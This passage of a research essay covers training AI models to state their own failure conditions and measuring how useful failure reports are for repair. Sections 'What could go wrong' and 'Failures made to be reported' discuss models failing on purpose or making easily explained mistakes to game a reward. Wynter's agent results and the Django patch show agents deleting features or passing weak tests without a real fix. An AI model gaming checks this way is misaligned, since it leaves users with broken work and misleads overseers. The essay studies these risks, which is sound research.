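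For larger models, it helped to measure the surprisal of the idiom or metaphor separately from the rest of the sentence. A high score at least points to a phrase the user could reword. But people had marked those phrases in advance, and the score doesn't show what other risky phrases would have in common.

Looking inside the model hasn't supplied this description either. Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 three tools that interpret the numbers inside a model as it processes text, but none improved its predictions of the effects of edits. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the resulting behaviour, but in the one tool the researchers examined closely, the output almost never stated that one caused the other.

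Other outside methods do describe failure conditions in ordinary language. *EvalTree* (2025) lists a model's weaknesses, such as "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles", and aims for descriptions that predict poor results on matching questions. *TIDE* (2026) uses one model to describe another's weaknesses, based on questions the second model failed and passed. *ProbeLLM* (2026) pairs failures with the most similar questions that the model answered correctly. This pairing is a good idea because a description based on failures alone might only identify the questions' topic.

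### How a model could learn to state failure conditions

These methods suggest a way to train a model to write failure conditions. None of the studies above tested the whole procedure.

1. **Propose.** The model reads a sample of its past attempts and their results, then writes a condition under which it expects to fail.
2. **Sample.** Another program collects new inputs, half of which meet the condition. The other half don't meet it but are otherwise similar. A separate person or model, who doesn't know the results, sorts the inputs.
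3. **Run.** A fixed copy of the model attempts each input several times, in new conversations that don't mention the condition.
4. **Check.** Tests or known answers determine which attempts failed.
5. **Reward.** The condition earns a reward for separating failures from successes, and training makes conditions like it more likely.

Let *F*<sub>1</sub> be the failure rate on inputs that meet the condition and *F*<sub>0</sub> the failure rate on the others. The simplest reward is

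*R* = *F*<sub>1</sub> − *F*<sub>0</sub>.

For the `randomNum` example, the original and renamed versions had failure rates of 26/30 and 1/30, so the reward would be the difference, about 0.83. A condition unrelated to the failures would earn about 0. The reward would also have to depend on how many failures the condition covers, because otherwise the model could earn a high reward by describing one known failure in great detail.

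| Part of the procedure | Closest demonstration | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a condition | *ProbeLLM* uses a model to describe another model's failures | Training can teach a model to write accurate conditions for itself |
| Testing the condition | Karvonen and colleagues edited prompts and measured the change | A condition found on a few prompts holds for a whole class of inputs |
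| Learning from the results | Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer yes-or-no questions about edits | A reward would improve written conditions as well |
| Keeping behaviour stable | Guo and colleagues used a penalty, and explanations kept up with small changes | The penalty still works when the model could gain by failing |

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for short tasks. A CHIVE investigation involves 5 to 15 edits and costs about $1–2 with a leading model. Cheaper models can do one for less than a tenth of that. Testing a condition on an agent that works for hours would be far more expensive.

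### What could go wrong

The model might learn to write conditions that nobody can use. "I fail on difficult questions" could earn a high reward if whoever sorts the inputs is good at judging difficulty, but a user wouldn't know from it what to change.

Models and rule authors can also disagree about what a vague rule means. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026), models wrote code under rules in ordinary language, and every genuine deviation involved a rule that didn't specify which inputs it covered. For instance, models decided that 0 didn't count as "invalid input" and returned `False`, which the rule's author hadn't intended, and nothing recorded that decision.

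One remedy is to have two people or models sort the inputs independently, and to reject any condition on which they often disagree. But a condition that is easy to check can still mislead the user. A model may fail on long questions because they tend to be complicated, in which case shortening them won't help. Editing one feature of an input at a time, as CHIVE does, is a better test of what the user should change.

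More worryingly, the model could fail on purpose to earn the reward. For example, it could predict failure on questions containing a semicolon, then answer those questions incorrectly. Having a fixed copy of the model attempt the questions removes this incentive, since the model's predictions can't affect the copy's answers. But the copy becomes outdated as training changes the model, so developers would have to replace it from time to time.

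A penalty for changing behaviour could keep the two versions close. Karvonen and colleagues tried one that left ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, and they suggest training self-explanation after all other training is complete. Their experiment gave the model no reason to fail deliberately, so we don't know whether the penalty would prevent deliberate failure. Having a separate model write the conditions might be safer, and would lose little if models really have little special access to their own workings.

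Even a failure condition that a model states honestly may not hold for new inputs. Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions in groups of four close variants. For the top 12 models, 61–85% of the groups with any failure had only one failed variant. A condition such as "I miscount overlapping objects" could therefore warn users about many images the model would handle correctly.

However, the failures followed a pattern. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the group's 89 failed attempts. This suggests that some details more specific than the type of task predict failure better, although they may be hard to put into words.

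*Where World Models Break* (2026) studies models that predict what will happen in a simulated environment. It recommends recording the model's results on nearby inputs as well as the input that caused the failure. In one case, changing only the starting position raised the average prediction error from 13 to 89 pixels. A failure condition could come with a similar record, so that users could see how close the researchers' tests came to their own case.

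The hardest problem is that many tasks have no checker. No test can determine whether a research plan is good, so step 4 would need another model as a judge. The trained model might then learn to predict what the judge will reject instead of its own failures. Checking whether repeated attempts agree would remove the need for a judge, but it would miss mistakes the model makes every time.

Some failures can be detected without knowing the correct answer. If a user's opinion changes a model's verdict on the facts of a dispute, at least one of the verdicts is wrong. Researchers can measure such changes by editing the prompt and running the model again. For other failures, they would have to train the model on tasks they can check and hope that its skill at predicting failures carries over to tasks they can't. In Karvonen and colleagues' work, models' yes-or-no predictions carried over to new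 settings, but their written explanations did so much less reliably.

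## How to measure whether a failure report is useful

Training a model to write failure conditions requires a way to score them, and a compiler developer needs a score to tell whether a new message is better than the old one. Studies so far have mostly used five measures, and each misses something.

| Measure | A study that used it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' ratings | Moraru and colleagues, on rewritten Python messages | Whether the reader makes the repair |
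| Next edit | Marceau and colleagues, on DrRacket | Whether the edit made the program worse |
| Time-to-fix | Santos and Becker, on C messages | What the reader learned along the way |
| Fix rate | Barik and colleagues, on Java faults | How many readers would have made the repair without the report |
| Recovery rate | Xu and Wu, on tool errors | Whether it would have been better to stop and ask the user |

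Fix rate comes closest to the definition of actionable, but it's only as reliable as the test that decides what counts as a repair. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* describes a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. A program can call `flush()` to send its output on immediately, but one part of Django ignored the call. A model's patch left `flush()` broken and instead flushed the output after every write. The project's test checked only that a flush had happened at some point, so the patch passed. It also caused an error on outputs with no flush operation, which had worked before.

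### Recovery gain

Even with a perfect test, a fix rate mixes the help a report gives with the skill of the reader and the difficulty of the fault. Subtracting a baseline separates them:

recovery gain = fix rate with the report − fix rate with a bare notice of failure,

where both rates are for the same reader and the same type of failure. A gain of zero means that the reader only needed to know that something had failed. A negative gain means that the report did harm.

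Xie and colleagues gave some of their robot agents only a notice of failure, so the gains follow directly from their results. Each report in the table includes everything in the one to its left.

| Reader | Fix rate with bare notice | Gain from measured error | Gain from hidden cause | Gain from repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | +10 points | +50 | +40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28% | −3 | +33 | +31 |
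| GPT-6 Astra | 29% | +21 | +43 | +57 |

Opus 5.5 gained most from reports that gave the cause of the failure, and GPT-6 Astra from reports that gave the repair, so no single report was best for every model. But the samples were small, and each model started from its own failures, so the models weren't all working on the same problems.

Krishnamurthi and Flatt gave every reader the same 60 programs. Their baseline was a list of failed tests, which contains more information than a bare notice of failure. Compared with that list, the most detailed type error message raised the fix rate by 19 points for Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 7 points for Haiku when the programs had no meaningful names.

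With the original names, Haiku could have gained at most 7 points, because it already repaired 93% of the programs from the failed tests alone. An alternative is to divide the gain by the baseline failure rate. By this measure, the detailed type error let Qwen repair 29% of its remaining failures and Haiku 40%, which reverses their order. Haiku's figure is very uncertain, though, because it represents only about 17 extra repairs in 600 attempts. The gain in points is more useful for deciding whether a better message is worth the effort, since it counts the extra repairs, while the share is fairer for comparing readers of different ability.

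The type of failure can matter even more than who reads the report. In Xu and Wu's experiment, stating the cause gained 21 points when login credentials had expired and lost 54 points when the agent had reached a rate limit.

A falsely reassuring report can also do harm. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) tested repairs to 98 statistical programs that ran normally but described their data wrongly. Models repaired 46% of the programs without feedback and 36% with feedback from unit tests, which had detected none of the faults. When the feedback covered whether the programs' probabilities were right, the models repaired 84%.

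### What to compare the report with

To measure recovery gain properly, researchers have to start every reader from the same saved failure. Otherwise, one reader's first edit changes the problem, and later reports are about different faults. The experiments with OProver and MAGENTA had this weakness, among others, so they couldn't show how much Lean's error messages contributed.

In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) took one failed proof for each of 167 difficult problems and gave the model Qwen3.6-27B four new attempts at each problem under several conditions.

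| What the model received with the problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| An instruction to write a correct proof | 45 |
| The instruction and a notice of failure | 33 |
| The instruction, the notice and the failed proof | 18 |
| The same, plus an error message from another problem | 26 or 27 |
| The same, plus the correct error message | 40 |

The value of Lean's message depends heavily on what it is compared with. When a model was given its failed proof, adding the message helped it solve 22 more problems, a gain of 13 percentage points. But the model did at least as well when it was given no information about the failure. The failed proof seems to have hurt the model, because it copied that proof in 17% of its new attempts. When it was given a failed proof of another theorem instead, it reproduced its own earlier proof less than 1% of the time. The correct message mostly made up for the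 harm caused by including the failed proof.

The message from another problem serves as a placebo. To make it plausible, Li and Li chose one version to match the correct message in length and general type of error. The placebo accounts for 8 or 9 of the 22 extra problems, so the rest of the benefit probably came from the correct message's content. Most of the benefit came from 50 problems where the failed proof used the syntax of an older version of Lean, which an error message can easily reveal. A second model, DeepSeek-Prover, got no clear benefit from the correct message.

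Without a placebo report, researchers can credit a report with an improvement that any text would have produced. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) gave small language models acting as maths tutors either the correct diagnosis of a student's misconception or a deliberately wrong one of the same type. The two kinds of diagnosis produced statistically indistinguishable results, even when the prompt told the tutor to address the diagnosis. Either the tutors weren't using the diagnosis or they could succeed without it.

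A fresh retry is a separate control, because an agent that can easily start again may not need to repair anything. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested three very small coding models on 290 cases in which eight earlier attempts had failed. Fresh attempts solved 26 cases. Retries that included the failed code solved only 8, and adding generic advice in the same format as a real report raised this to 11. Adding facts from the failed test run raised it to 26, the same number as fresh attempts. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), retrying with a diagnosis corrected 18.5% of 1,068 failures, compared with 15.1% without one. A software check could find a false equation in only a third of those failures, so there was often nothing specific to report.

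Retrying from scratch helps when failures are partly bad luck, but it helps much less when an agent makes the same mistake every time. On Xie and colleagues' robot tasks, where the obvious plan always fails, GPT-6 Astra succeeded within three attempts 62% of the time when each retry started without memory of earlier attempts, and 86% of the time when it kept a record of them.

Finally, the measurement should include how much the model reads. In a longer experiment by Li and Li, Qwen read about 9,100 tokens per repair attempt and 115 per fresh attempt, because each repair prompt contained earlier failures. When both methods had 200,000 tokens, fresh attempts succeeded 26 percentage points more often, though with only 11 problems this could be chance. But a good report can reduce the amount of reading. In Krishnamurthi and Flatt's experiment, Qwen read about 34,000 tokens per successful repair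 with the lists of failed tests and about 14,000 with the detailed type errors.

### Scoring a failure condition

Recovery gain doesn't apply to a failure condition, because the condition comes before any failure. It needs two other numbers:

- *precision*, the share of cases meeting the condition that fail;
- *coverage*, the share of all failures that meet the condition.

Suppose a model fails on 200 of 1,000 cases, a base rate of 0.2. Its failure report gives a condition that 150 of the cases meet, and 120 of those fail. The condition's precision is 120/150 = 0.8, and its coverage is 120/200 = 0.6. A useless condition can score well on precision or coverage, but not on both.

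| Condition | Cases that meet it | Failures among them | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The condition above | 150 | 120 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| "I may fail on any question" | 1,000 | 200 | 0.2 | 1 |
| The result of a coin toss | About 500 | About 100 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| An exact copy of one failed question | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.005 |

Whether the first condition is good enough depends on how much an unnoticed failure costs compared with a check. Checking an answer by hand is worthwhile if the chance of failure times the cost of an unnoticed failure exceeds the cost of the check. Without the condition, a user should check everything if an unnoticed failure costs more than 5 times as much as a check, and nothing otherwise. With the condition, checking the 150 flagged cases is worthwhile if an unnoticed failure costs more than 1.25 times as much as a check. The other 850 cases contain 80 failures,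 so checking them is worthwhile only if an unnoticed failure costs more than about 10.6 times as much. The condition saves the user money when the cost ratio is between these two values.

Coverage has to be measured on the mix of cases that users actually bring. The training procedure outlined earlier would draw half its inputs from cases that meet the condition. With the failure rates above, measuring on that mix would leave precision at 0.8 but make coverage look like 0.89.

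Someone other than the model also has to be able to apply the condition. "I fail on questions that I misunderstand" could score close to 1 on both measures if the model sorted the cases itself after seeing the results, but a user couldn't apply it to a new question. So in the training procedure, someone who doesn't know the results sorts new inputs.

### Warnings that nobody acts on

In the example, 30 of the 150 flagged cases were false alarms because the model would have succeeded. In ordinary software development, nobody knows whether each warning is correct. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, a paper from Amazon, explains that companies therefore more often count the warnings that lead to a code change during the same review. A low count can mean that the warnings are false or that they aren't actionable.

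Google uses a similar measure for static analysis, which looks for likely faults in code without running it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) defines an "effective false positive" as a warning on which developers take no positive action. This includes a correct warning that a developer doesn't understand and does nothing about, but not an incorrect one that still leads developers to make the code more readable.

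Google allows no effective false positives from checks that stop a program from compiling, and limits them to 10% of warnings shown during code review. "Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google" states that its first author initially chose the 10% figure "somewhat arbitrarily", but reports that it suits developers and matches the limits at other companies.

At Google, reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each warning. A "Not useful" click sends a bug report to the team responsible for the check. If such clicks pass the 10% limit, Google disables the check until its developers improve it. In early 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times.

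One of these checks warned programmers who passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, somebody complained that the warning was wrong, because the number of values matched the number of placeholders in the text. The warning was right every time, because the function recognised only the placeholder `%s` and the programmers had used others. When the team added this restriction to the message, the complaints stopped. Only the wording had changed, so a measure of the check's accuracy would have shown no improvement.

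The rate of effective false positives relies on developers ignoring bad warnings, which agents often don't do. Wynter asked three Claude models to review correct code and fix any problems. Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 changed the code in all 25 of their runs, and Haiku 4.5 changed it in 16. Haiku and Sonnet also each edited correct code in 12 of 15 runs when they received comments from GitHub Copilot, an automated reviewer. If an agent acts on every warning, the rate is zero however bad the warnings are. To test warnings on agents, researchers have to include correct programs and count the needless edits.

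### Faults that vanish without a repair

Wynter's main experiment shows how a careless definition of success can change which model looks best. Each of 25 proposed changes to open-source projects added a small feature with at least one planted fault, and each model worked on every change five times. An agent could remove the fault by deleting the file that contained it, but this also removed the new feature. The table gives the success rate under three definitions. The agents with findings had a list of faults from a commercial checker whose warning about deleted files was turned off.

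| Agent | Fault gone | Fault gone, no new file removed | Also compiles and keeps the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, alone | 38% | 28% | 26% |
| Sonnet 5.5, alone | 72% | 47% | 46% |
| Fable 5.1, alone | 80% | 45% | 45% |
| Haiku 4.5, with findings | 86% | 71% | 54% |
| Sonnet 5.5, with findings | 97% | 74% | 70% |
| Fable 5.1, with findings | 100% | 86% | 85% |

Fable alone did better than Sonnet alone when the only measure was whether the fault was gone. But Fable had removed the feature in 44 of 125 runs, and the two models scored about the same on the other two measures. The agents may not have been trying to cheat, because deleting the file satisfies an instruction to fix any problems the change introduced.

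Turning on the warning about deleted files reduced removals from 17 to 0 for Fable, from 29 to 2 for Sonnet and from 19 to 7 for Haiku. But agents also lost the feature in ways the warning didn't cover. Across all the experiments, 21 repairs to Python projects kept the file but deleted the new behaviour inside it.

An incomplete report can also lower the fix rate. One change broke four calls to the same function, and the checker reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed that call and stopped, although it had repaired the fault every time without the checker's findings.

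Wynter works for the company that sells the checker, and the same team wrote the software that scored the results. It is reassuring that the team wrote its scoring rules before running the agents and has published the outcome of every run, but no outsider has audited the repairs. The agents with findings sometimes had a second session as well as narrower instructions, so the figures don't show how much the checker's reports alone improved recovery. The deletion results are more convincing because the same agents were tested under the same instructions with the warning on and off.

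### Failures made to be reported

Recovery gain would be a risky reward for a model that reports its own failures, because the model also causes them. It could raise its score by making mistakes that are easy to explain. For example, a model that left out one necessary line, hid the omission well and then reported it exactly would gain nearly 100 points.

Here is an invented comparison of two models, each with 100 tasks:

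| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved at once | 80 | 60 |
| Failures | 20 | 40 |
| Repaired after a bare notice | 5 | 4 |
| Repaired after the model's report | 10 | 28 |
| Recovery gain | 25 points | 60 points |
| Tasks solved in the end | 90 | 88 |

Model B has a much higher recovery gain, but its user gets fewer finished tasks and makes nearly three times as many repairs. As with failure conditions, a developer could remove this incentive by having a fixed copy of the model do the tasks. They should also track how many tasks the model solves on the first attempt. None of the studies covered here rewarded a model for recovery gain, so we don't know how readily models would learn to exploit it.

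### One test for a type checker and a model

A type checker and a language model can be compared on the same failures if the model writes programs in a typed language with the checker turned off. Some of the programs will contain type errors, and for each of these there can be one report from the checker and one from the model. Nobody seems to have run this test, but it could work as follows:

1. A model writes several hundred programs. After each one, it states whether the program works and, if not, what is wrong. The researchers save everything, then run the type checker and a set of hidden tests.
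2. For each program with a type error, several fresh copies of a reader start from the same files. One copy receives a bare notice of failure, one the checker's report, one the model's statement, and one a plausible report about a different program. A further copy receives only the original task and starts again.
3. Every copy has the same budget, which includes the cost of reading. Software outside the reader enforces the budget and decides whether to accept a repair, an arrangement that Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, built into an agent loop.
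4. A repair counts if the program passes the hidden tests and still has all its features. People inspect a sample of the repairs for the kind of mistake that Django's test missed.
5. Working programs go through the same process, to count needless edits after false alarms.
6. The researchers repeat the test with weaker and stronger models as readers, and with programmers if they can afford it. They calculate a recovery gain for each reader and type of error, treating each program, rather than each run, as one piece of evidence.

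If the model wrongly reports success, the reader should see that report, because a real user would. Suppose readers fix 40% of programs after a bare error notice and 70% after an accurate self-report, but the model reports only 60% of its failures and readers leave the rest alone. The overall fix rate is then 0.6 × 70% = 42%, only 2 points better than printing "error" every time. A type checker whose reports raised the fix rate by 10 points would be more useful on these failures.

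The comparison between the type checker and the model works only for type errors. If a program has the right types but adds up the wrong numbers, the type checker will report nothing, but the model might catch the mistake. An average over all failures would depend mostly on how many of each kind the researchers included, so they should report the gains for each kind separately. A research plan or an essay may have no hidden tests. Experts could judge the repairs instead, but the resulting gain wouldn't be on the same scale as one measured with tests.

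Recovery gain also leaves out what programmers learn when a type checker reports nothing. If the checker works correctly, the lack of a report proves that the program contains no type errors, whereas a model may report nothing because it failed to detect a mistake.
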